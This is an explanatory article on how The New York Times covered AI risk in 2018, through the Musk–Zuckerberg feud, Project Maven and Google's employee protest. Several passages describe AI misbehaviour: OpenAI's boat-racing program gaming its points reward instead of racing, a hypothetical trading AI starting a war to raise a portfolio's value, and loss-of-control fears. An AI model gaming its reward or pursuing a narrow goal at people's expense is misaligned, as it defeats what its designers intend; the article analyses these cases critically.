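# The New York Times on AI Risk in 2018: The Zuckerberg–Musk Feud and Project Maven

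## The dispute and the paper's coverage before 2018

In 2018 The New York Times covered the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through a dispute among technology leaders over machines smarter than people and a revolt at Google over Project Maven. The best-known figures on opposing sides of the dispute were Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with machine learning. On June 9, 2018, the Times reporter Cade Metz linked the two conflicts in an article headlined "Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots".

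By the time that article appeared, people had been arguing publicly about the "danger" of AI for about four years, using the word to mean at least three different things. Musk had warned about two of them.

### Three dangers under one word

The most speculative danger concerned superintelligence, a machine that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The worry is that people might build such a machine, give it goals that turn out to be subtly wrong, and then be unable to correct it or turn it off. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes extinction among the hypothesised results of losing control, but notes that researchers have described the routes to catastrophe only in general terms.

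Autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots", select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. They do not require superintelligence. A cheap drone with mediocre image recognition would qualify, and its recognition errors would be part of the danger. People are still involved, since they design, buy and deploy the weapons. Johnson and Verdicchio, whose work is summarised in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), warn that people debating AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the autonomy of the humans behind the harm.

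AI systems already in use also posed risks, because they make mistakes and people can misuse them. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to assess defendants.

Researchers now routinely separate these worries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorts news reports of AI harms using a scheme with separate entries for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, AI that fails to work reliably, and people who use AI to build or fire weapons. The scheme lists autonomous weapons under misuse, next to cyberattacks.

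The distinction between autonomous weapons and superintelligence matters because the two risks have different remedies. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not address the risk from superintelligence. AI safety, which is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend and avoid causing harm, does little about a general who wants a weapon and gets one that works as intended.

### What Musk and Zuckerberg argued

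In August 2014 Musk recommended on Twitter *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet gave no argument, but the book is about losing control of AI, not about weapons. Musk and Zuckerberg argued about the danger over dinner that November. They quarreled publicly in July 2017.

That month Musk spoke to the National Governors Association. He asked for government regulation of AI because it could pose a "fundamental risk to the existence of civilization", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*. Regulators usually wait for accidents, but Musk wanted them to act first. He complained that the danger seemed too "ethereal" for anyone to react to "until people see robots going down the street killing people". He seems to have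 meant this to illustrate how slowly the public reacts, not as a forecast. The remark brought killer robots into the superintelligence debate nearly a year before the Times headline did.

Musk's reasoning is clearer in a scenario he had described in a Werner Herzog documentary and repeated to the governors in similar form. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, gave the documentary version, in which an investment fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI works out that a war would push defence shares up and consumer shares down, so it buys defence shares, bets against consumer shares, and starts a war.

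Vanian, writing in Fortune, presented this as a warning about unethical use, which looks like a misreading. The fund's instruction is ordinary and doesn't call for a war; the trouble comes from a capable system that takes a narrow goal literally. The scenario doesn't explain how a trading program would acquire the means to start a war, and gaps like this made many AI researchers impatient with Musk. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told Wired that he and others had tried and failed to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers."

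Zuckerberg answered on July 23, during a live video broadcast on Facebook. Without naming Musk, he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being negative and, in some ways, "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors diagnose the sick, so people who argued against AI were also arguing against those benefits, and he could not see how they did that in good conscience.

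Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg posted again about the promise of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, and mentioned a Facebook paper that had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian thought Zuckerberg mentioned the award to show that his understanding was not as limited as Musk had claimed.

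Zuckerberg and Musk mostly did not answer each other's arguments. Zuckerberg argued against stopping AI, but Musk, whose cars depended on it, had asked for regulation. Musk did not explain whether rules strict enough to prevent a distant catastrophe would also delay the safer cars and better diagnoses. Neither man gave a figure for the harm from such a delay or for the odds of disaster, and without some idea of both it is hard to say which of them was being irresponsible.

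In August 2017, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, were among 116 experts who signed an open letter urging the United Nations to block lethal autonomous weapons, as The Guardian reported in *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017). Someone could sign that letter while believing superintelligence was a fantasy, and Zuckerberg's complaint about doomsday scenarios did not apply to it. But because Musk had warned about superintelligence only a few weeks earlier, a casual reader could easily take the two warnings for one.

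### What the Times had already printed

The Times had covered military AI and AI safety separately before Metz put them in one article.

*Pentagon Turns to Silicon Valley for Edge in Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff, May 2016) described how Defense Secretary Ashton Carter was courting the technology industry. Carter was making his fourth visit to Silicon Valley in little more than a year, after 20 years in which no defense secretary had gone there. His "Third Offset" strategy relied on computer-based weapons to keep the United States ahead of China and Russia. Earlier planners had relied first on nuclear arms and then on better conventional weapons. This time the government did not own the technology, and Carter conceded that the Pentagon could no longer expect to control its pace. Markoff also reported that younger Silicon Valley executives, particularly in AI research, had shown little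 interest in military uses of their work.

The article also covered the question of how far military AI should go. Carter's deputy, Robert Work, favoured "centaur" systems that combine AI with human fighters and react faster than humans alone. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and a leader of the movement to ban autonomous weapons, wanted a line that the country would not cross. Paul Scharre, a weapons analyst at the Center for a New American Security, doubted that anyone could clearly separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The article described most of the elements of the Maven conflict two years early, with a military that needed private AI and engineers who preferred not to supply it. It did not mention superintelligence.

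Metz's August 2017 article, "Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves", used a video game to illustrate AI safety. At OpenAI, a research laboratory that Musk had helped to found, Dario Amodei showed Metz a program that had taught itself to play a boat-racing game. Because the program earned points for hitting targets along the course, it drove in circles collecting points instead of racing, crashing into other boats and catching fire. Amodei and his colleague Paul Christiano were working on a remedy in which people regularly guide the system while it learns.

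The boat game is a small-scale example of the problem with Musk's investment fund, where the designers rewarded something other than what they wanted. It is weaker evidence for Musk's larger fear than it may look, because anyone watching can see that the boat has gone wrong and switch the game off. People disagree about whether that would be possible with a far more capable system. But the article did explain to Times readers how an AI system could go wrong, which the tweets had not.

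### How often the Times printed the fear

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tried to measure how the Times usually covered AI, which two articles cannot establish. They collected the full text of every Times article from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million, and kept the somewhat over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed. The list had separate items for "loss of control" and "military applications", two concerns that the phrase "killer robots" combines.

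An article counted as expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs carried the label. The yearly figures are shares of that year's AI articles, which means that a general boom in AI coverage cannot by itself push a concern upwards. The main results:

- AI coverage rose sharply from late 2009, after a low point in 1995.
- Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period.
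- The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.
- Worry about AI's effect on jobs also grew sharply in recent years, while complaints that AI was making too little progress had peaked in 1988 and then declined.

The tripling is based on small numbers. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Because labels were sparse, they accepted one if any of three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on military applications, where 81% of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors, but also 41% of the genuine cases. They reported no such test for loss of control. If the error rate there was similar and stayed steady over the years, the upward trend holds, though the figure for any single year is unreliable.

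They also trained a program on the Times labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where the same fear rose in the same way. This makes it less likely that the trend was specific to one newspaper.

The label was broad. One of the study's examples, a Times article from 2009, reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to humans losing control of computer systems doing everything from "waging war to chatting with customers". Horvitz co-chaired that group, which met at Asilomar in California, eight years before the better-known AI meeting there in 2017. Another example, published in 2015, two years before Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg, explained why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worried about AI, starting with machines that make decisions without having any morality.

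Later content studies that include the Times broadly agree. *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) manually analyzed 1,039 articles from the Times and The Washington Post, published between 1985 and 2020, for their frames, meaning how each article presents what the story is about, who its sides are and what is at stake. It also found more optimism than pessimism, and a slight rise in military stories from 2014 as the debate over autonomous weapons picked up. Its darkest frame, "Frankenstein monster", presented AI as a crucial threat to humankind or to what it means to be human. This frame was especially prominent in articles about work, where the threat was job loss, so a count of the most dystopian stories would include some that were not about extinction.

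The Times seems to have become more critical of AI later, but not more apocalyptic. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles from mid-2021 to mid-2022, 60 of them from the Times. Of the Times articles, 43% mainly stressed AI's drawbacks and 38% its benefits. Across the three newspapers in the sample, only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent. Fast and Horvitz coded articles differently, so their percentages are only loosely comparable with these.

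*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) is the study closest to the events of 2018. Its authors searched five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 16, 2018 and analysed a sample of 399 articles. The search found 1,475 articles in the Times, a clear majority whether the total is the stated 2,485 or the sum of the five papers' counts, which differs. Ethics came up in 8.1% of the sampled articles from 2017 and 26.8% of those from 2018, and threat was also a more frequent topic in 2018 than in any earlier year. The articles discussed job losses, privacy and misuse fairly specifically, but threats to human existence only vaguely. People from companies were sources in 64.7% of the sample and scientists in 29.1%.

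## Project Maven and military AI in the Times, February to June 2018

The Times's 2018 coverage of military AI began with a consumer drone. In *Good News*, Metz (2018) described a drone from the start-up Skydio that could follow a person without a pilot. According to the shortened version in the Bend Bulletin, *AI is getting cheaper, making it easier to misuse* (2018), the drone cost $2,499 and Skydio had built it from ordinary cameras, open-source software and cheap chips.

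Metz used the drone to introduce *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that researchers from 14 institutions, including OpenAI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, released on February 20. It covered digital, physical and political threats. Metz's examples included software that finds security holes, convincing fake audio and video, and "spear phishing", where an attacker uses a victim's personal details to write a scam message. Spear phishing took a lot of human labour, which AI could make unnecessary. The report advised other researchers not to share their work widely until they understood its risks.

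Most of these threats involve people misusing AI that works as intended, not superintelligence. The Skydio drone was not a weapon, but its ability to keep a camera on a moving person is useful to armies as well as skiers. Two weeks later, readers learned that Google was helping the Pentagon with a related problem.

Gizmodo broke the story of Google's part in Project Maven on March 6. Conger and Cameron's article, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, also reported that some employees were outraged. The Intercept reported on the contract that month too.

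Metz followed on March 15 with "Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.", which WRAL TechWire republished. He credited the Google news to "two news outlets" but wrote mainly about talent. The big technology companies were hiring AI experts at salaries the government could not match, while China had promised to lead the world in AI by 2030. Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon and was forming a task force on the problem, called it "a Sputnik moment". Metz also explained why engineers distrusted the government, citing Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance and the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it unlock an iPhone.

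Markoff had described the same need and reluctance in 2016. By March 2018, a specific company had a contract, and people could argue about what its software did.

### What Maven's software did

The Pentagon had far more drone video than people to watch it. Gregory Allen, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security whom Metz quoted in March, had written in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the footage from one drone (Allen, 2017). Much of the work was tedious, with analysts watching screens, counting cars and people, and typing the counts into a spreadsheet or a slide.

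Maven was meant to automate the counting. People first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand. Engineers used these to train neural networks to recognise the same kinds of objects in new footage. Analysts tried early versions and told the engineers what was going wrong. In December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding, analysts supporting drone missions against the Islamic State began using the first algorithms. Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million.

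Google probably had little to do with that first version, since it had won its contract only in September. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept showed Air Force analysts testing Google's technology from June 2018. The initial work was to detect and classify objects and, to a limited extent, track them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* gives the official account from 2017. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project's team, said the team would start with 38 classes of objects and hoped to let one analyst do the work of two or three. He added that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

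The software marked an object in the video and labeled it, for example as a vehicle. People still had to judge whether the label was right, what the vehicle was doing there, whether anyone in it was a lawful target, and whether to attack. An autonomous weapon would make at least the last decision itself. Maven did not control missiles, so it would be wrong to call it a killer robot.

Maven could still affect who got killed. Allen thought the stakes were low when AI only counted cars, but he noted that analysts also use drone surveillance to decide whether someone is taking part in hostilities and may be attacked. Conger and Cameron reported that Maven let the military track individuals as they came and went. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reported that the team also paired its algorithm with Minotaur, a tool that works out an object's coordinates and shows them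 on a map. If the software mislabels a farmer's truck and a tired analyst accepts the label, a person still decides whether to strike, but bases that decision on the software's mistake.

How often that might happen is unknown. The Intercept (2019) asked the Pentagon for its records on Google's work. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them, saying they contained "critical infrastructure security information". It has not published the list of 38 classes or the false positive rate, and without that rate outsiders cannot tell whether Maven made strikes more or less accurate.

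### The employee letter

Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on April 4, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, that more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology".

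The employees' letter was the Times's first large addition to the story. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* credited Gizmodo with the original news and the Times with the letter, which the Times published in full. Bloomberg's Mark Bergen reported that almost 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees had signed by mid-May. The total eventually came close to 5,000, according to *Inside Google’s Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). That was a very large petition by Google's standards, but only about one employee in twenty signed it, and we can't infer from it what the rest thought.

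Shane and Wakabayashi presented the letter as part of a "culture clash" between Silicon Valley and the federal government. That description fits only loosely, because the employees who wrote the letter were arguing with their own managers, who wanted the government's business. Their argument was commercial as well as moral. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software for Dept. of* quotes their warning that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand" and make it harder to hire. They added that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology.

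On April 19 the Times ran an opinion piece, *Why Silicon Valley Shouldn't Work With the Pentagon* (Malcomson, 2018), that opposed such partnerships for a different reason. Malcomson was less concerned with Silicon Valley's values than with American strength. He argued that the United States owed much of its military edge to a technology sector that the state did not dominate, and that it would lose that advantage by copying China's fusion of the state and the technology sector. A single pilot contract was far from fusion, so the argument seems stronger against the contracts that might follow, including a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion that Google was also pursuing.

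People from one Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, appear often in this coverage. Paul Scharre, one of its directors, co-wrote the February report on malicious use. Work was setting up his task force with the center, Allen was a fellow there, and Malcomson's piece featured Work and another fellow of the center, Elsa Kania. They did not all share one view, and Metz made clear that Work had been the driving force behind Maven. Still, Times readers heard about the military's needs largely from a small circle of people who knew each other.

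### Was the work "non-offensive"?

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told employees that the Maven work was not for offensive use. A Google spokesperson had told Gizmodo much the same in March, adding that the technology "flags images for human review". Greene gave Bergen the example of scanning drone footage for landmines, which she described as "saving lives kind of things". Google told him that the software was not meant to identify targets.

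Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and opposed the contract, replied that nobody could draw a clear line between offensive and other uses.

Whittaker seems to be right about the software. A program that finds trucks does the same calculation whether the analyst wants to protect a convoy or bomb one, and Google would not be there to see which. The Pentagon's own language also weakened Greene's case, since Cukor had spoken of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". The Intercept (2018) reported that the military had asked bidders for technology to help analysts better target strikes against the Islamic State. At most, "non-offensive" could describe the part that Google built, not how the Air Force would use it.

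Military projects still differ from one another, even without a clear line between them. Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, had signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. He told Bergen that giving the military Gmail was fine and that other cases lay along a continuum. So opponents had to explain why Maven was too far along that continuum, and they had two main arguments.

One concern was that the work could lead to autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes, who directs the weapons charity Article 36, said that this kind of software "could be a stepping stone" to machines that decide what is a target. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland who resigned over Maven, told Kowitt that the company was "building several steps toward killer drones". Autonomous weapons need accurate detection, but so do self-driving cars, so the argument depends on whether the military would later remove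 the person who decides. Officials said they would not field lethal weapons without human judgment, but Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, pointed out that they had not ruled it out for the future.

The other argument was about secrecy. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said Maven was in an ethical "gray area" because the public did not know how the military would use the software. This objection holds even if Greene was sincere and Maven never led to an autonomous weapon.

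### The emails and the "identity crisis"

The Times published its fullest account, "How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google", by Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi, on May 30. The reporters had obtained internal emails from September 2017, when Google's managers were discussing how to announce the contract. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, had advised her colleagues to avoid any mention of AI. She feared reporters would take up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

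The next day The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) printed more of the same exchange. Li had called the subject "red meat to the media" and reminded her colleagues of Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war. So people at Google were already worrying that the public would connect Maven with Musk's warnings, about nine months before Metz did so in the Times.

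Li's emails are good evidence that managers expected trouble and preferred to keep quiet, but weak evidence about what the software was for. In the published parts, she worried about publicity and wanted to protect the "very positive images" that Google Cloud had built around AI. She did not write that Google was building weapons. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed, which also made it easy to keep quiet.

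The emails also cast doubt on what employees had heard about money. Three figures were in circulation:

- Greene told a staff meeting that the contract was for "only" $9 million, as the Times reported.
- Aileen Black, who worked in Google's defence sales team, wrote in September 2017 that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months.
- Black also wrote that, as the program grew, she expected spending of $250 million a year.

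The Intercept published Black's figures on May 31, a day before the Times used them. The first two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year, and Greene could have been giving a roughly annual figure. No one has confirmed that she was, and if she was, she left out a lot.

The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's own expected revenue, but Black wrote that "spend is budgeted at" that amount, which could mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole program. In that case, if Google had kept its share of roughly half, it would have earned about $125 million to $150 million a year. Either way, the sales team saw Maven as the start of something much larger, and Black linked it directly to the Pentagon's coming move to cloud computing.

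In the May 30 article, the Times framed Maven as a clash between Google's ideals and its business. Google had once told its staff "Don't be evil" and had let military contracts lapse at some companies it acquired, including the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Now it wanted to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and the Pentagon was a very big customer.

Google's past was less pure than the frame implies. Columbia Journalism Review noted that defence-related grants had helped pay for the research behind the original search engine, and cited the writer Yasha Levine's claim that Google had sold customised software to American intelligence agencies since 2003. Both sides also made ethical and business arguments, though the frame assigns one kind to each. The letter warned of damage to Google's brand and recruitment, and some defenders of the contract thought it was the more ethical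 choice.

The Times also reported the case for Google's involvement. Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi noted that better analysis of drone video could reduce civilian deaths, that the Pentagon would hardly give up on AI if Google left, and that China and other countries were investing heavily in military AI. They also reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told employees the week before that he thought it better for the world if militaries dealt with a company like Google and not only with traditional defence contractors.

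Aaron Pressman, writing in Fortune (2018), credited the Times with "considerable new detail and nuance" but called Brin's argument a rationalisation that could justify almost anything. This is a little harsh, because the argument could be sound if Google changed how the military used the technology, for example by insisting on testing or refusing some uses. But Brin would have to show that Google had such influence, and the only term of the deal that leaked gave it a say over press releases. The claim about civilian deaths also needs evidence. Better recognition could spare bystanders, or it could make strikes easier and so more frequent, and the Pentagon withheld the error rates that might help to settle the question.

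### Google backs out and writes rules

Greene announced on Friday, June 1, that Google would not seek another Maven contract. Gizmodo again had the story first, and the Times reported it the same day. By then about a dozen employees had resigned. Gray (2018) noted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that Gizmodo had also been first to report the resignations. More than 700 academics had signed a letter supporting the protest.

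Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose Maven today, according to Gizmodo, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Later that year Pichai played the protest down. He told a Times conference, "We don't run the company by referendum," and said he had listened to the people actually building AI. Greene's version seems more believable because she gave it to employees at the time and had little reason to flatter the protesters.

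Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told colleagues that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on June 7. The text from Google lists seven objectives, among them that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be "built and tested for safety". It then names four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

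- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights or international law.

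Google said that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Times put both this and the pledge not to build AI for weapons at the top of its report, as the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Promises Its AI Will Not Be Used For Weapons* shows. The Times also reported that Google might hold back some research that others could misuse, which is close to what the February report had recommended. It quoted the surveillance rule as referring to norms "of human rights", but those words do not appear in Google's posted copy, which doesn't specify which norms count.

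The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", and Google gave them a much narrower ban on weapons. The wording of the principles leaves it unclear whether they would have ruled out even Maven. Google could argue that the software's principal purpose was to sort video, and that it did not "directly" facilitate injury because an analyst, a commander and a pilot came between the software's label and anyone being hurt. An opponent could answer that finding people to strike is as direct as intelligence work gets.

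One of the seven objectives gave Google even more latitude. In judging a possible use, Google would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. Walker's email shows that Google's internal ethics review had approved the company that was taking over Maven, so in practice Google's servers could go on supporting the project that its employees had wanted it to leave.

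The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) called the AI Principles useless and complained of their "wiggle room". Castelino thought it unclear whether they could hold Google to account or keep it out of similar programs. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the pledge, and her campaign pressed Google to support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons as well. A treaty would bind governments, whereas only Google enforced the AI Principles, and it could rewrite them. Google dropped the weapons and surveillance clauses in February 2025, according to TechRadar, and had a new Pentagon AI contract by 2026, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

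## The article of June 9, 2018, and its account of the split

Metz's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) went online on a Saturday and ran the next day on the front of the business section under the headline "Moguls and Killer Robots". Metz told the story mainly through four scenes. The Times had new material for two of them: a previously unreported dinner and a recording of an argument at an exclusive conference.

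### From a dinner in Palo Alto to Congress

On November 19, 2014, Zuckerberg hosted Musk for dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other Facebook executives joined them, and the Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI. According to Yann LeCun, who led the lab, Musk told the group, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." The article reports little else of the conversation. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss it in detail, so the account depends on one named guest, LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg and was recalling the remark more than three years later.

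A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Metz also described a recent Tesla earnings call on which Musk scolded the news media for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Zuckerberg had used much the same argument against Musk in July 2017. Musk could consistently want safer cars now and fear superintelligence later, though Metz found his stance remarkable for someone who kept warning about AI.

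In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, held a private meeting at the Asilomar Hotel on the California coast. Musk, who had given the institute $10 million, sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence. Each panelist was asked whether superintelligence was possible. They all said "Yes" until Musk said "No". The room laughed, because everyone knew he thought it was both possible and very dangerous. When asked how people could live alongside it, he proposed connecting brains directly to machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a start-up with $100 million to attempt this.

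The panel is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, because an institute devoted to such risks had organised the meeting. The panel also addressed only whether superintelligence was possible. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was also at Asilomar and thought worrying about superintelligence was a waste of time.

In March 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, debated Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, at a conference in Palm Springs run by Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Harris warned that in an arms race researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, implying that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. Harris said he would take that personally "if it actually made sense". Etzioni then came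 up from the audience and criticised Harris for three minutes. He said that AI systems were too limited to justify spending so much time on superintelligence, and that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He called the idea "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

Brooks had a point, because no experiment in 2018 could have tested what a superintelligent machine would do, but that also made any confident claim that it would be harmless untestable.

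The article's last scene was Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in April 2018, after the scandals over Facebook's handling of private data and its role in spreading misinformation. He planned to use AI to fix some of these problems, but conceded that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". He was talking about software Facebook already had, though Metz's placement of the remark near the end of the article makes it read like a concession to Musk.

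### Who was quoted

Metz quoted eight people directly:

- Four were worried to some degree: Musk, Harris, Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.
- Three thought the worry overdone: Zuckerberg, Brooks and Etzioni.
- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab DeepMind, called both Musk's views and Zuckerberg's extreme.

That is a fair balance in numbers, but it is less even among the people with a background in AI research. Brooks and Etzioni were firmly against Musk, while Selman said only that "we cannot understand their impact", referring to systems people were already creating. A reader could easily have concluded that Etzioni was right about who was on which side.

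LeCun supplied the dinner scene, but Metz quoted none of LeCun's opinions. He also did not quote Bostrom, whose book had started much of the argument and whose influence, Metz wrote, some would call fear-mongering. The most surprising omission is autonomous weapons, which nobody quoted in the article discusses, even though its headline mentions "killer robots." Metz quoted neither Google's protesters nor the Pentagon.

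### AlphaGo

The first of Metz's two technical examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Even top researchers had expected this to take another decade, and two weeks earlier LeCun had said such a machine was unlikely to exist. A few months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade.

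The example shows that experts can badly underestimate the speed of progress, but not that AlphaGo learned as efficiently as a person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. When they asked machine-learning researchers how long it would take for AI to beat the best players with only as much practice as those players had, the median answer was almost 18 years.

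Metz's broader point about timing has held up well. The same researchers, surveyed in 2016, expected that machines would not be able to fully automate the job of AI researcher for about 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Fast progress makes the question of danger more urgent but doesn't answer it.

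### How the boat went wrong

The other example was OpenAI's boat-racing program, which Metz had already described to Times readers in 2017. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains the mechanism. The program used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It went wrong in these steps:

1. The researchers wanted a program that would finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.
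2. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. It gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.
3. Training therefore favoured whatever earned points, and finishing mattered only as far as it helped with that.
4. In an isolated lagoon, three targets reappeared after a boat had hit them. The program learned to turn in a circle and time its movements to hit all three as they came back.
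5. Despite the crashes, circling earned more points than completing the course, so training reinforced it.

An example with made-up numbers shows why step 5 follows. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that hits every target and finishes the race gets 300 points in total. A boat that circles in the lagoon gets 30 points per lap, so it passes the other boat's score on its eleventh lap and keeps scoring. The real program scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

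Metz called this "the kind of unpredictability" that raises grave concerns about AI. The behaviour did surprise OpenAI, but the main problem was what the program's designers had rewarded. The program was already very good at earning points, so making it better at that would not have helped. A less capable program might never have found the lagoon and might have had to race.

So the boat supports only one premise of the fear of superintelligence, that capable people can give a system the wrong goal without noticing. The boat couldn't affect anything outside the game, and OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as having the program imitate human players or having people evaluate what it did, though it warned that these might have shortcomings of their own. The AI company Anthropic later used the same example to introduce a study of how gaming a goal in this way can, in principle, develop into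 more worrying behaviour. Metz left out that step, which connects the boat to Musk's fear.

### "Killer robots" and "unintended consequences"

The phrase "killer robots" appears only in the headlines. Metz mentioned autonomous weapons in one sentence of the article, writing that a new breed of them "can't be far away", but the feud he described was about superintelligence. The line under the online headline more accurately called the subject of the dispute "something that doesn't exist yet". Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so Metz may not have chosen the phrase.

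Metz connected the feud to Maven and to Facebook's troubles through the idea of "unintended consequences". The idea fits the boat and Facebook, which had not set out to spread misinformation, but it doesn't fit Maven. The Pentagon intended the software to find things in drone video, and the employees who signed the petition objected to that use. Many of them would still have wanted Google to drop the project if the software had worked perfectly.

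The Maven paragraph also gave an outdated value for the contract, $9 million, which Metz called "chicken feed" for Google. The Times had already reported the higher figures from Google's internal emails. Perhaps because the Sunday section had already closed, Metz didn't mention the AI Principles that Google had published two days before, which included a pledge on weapons.

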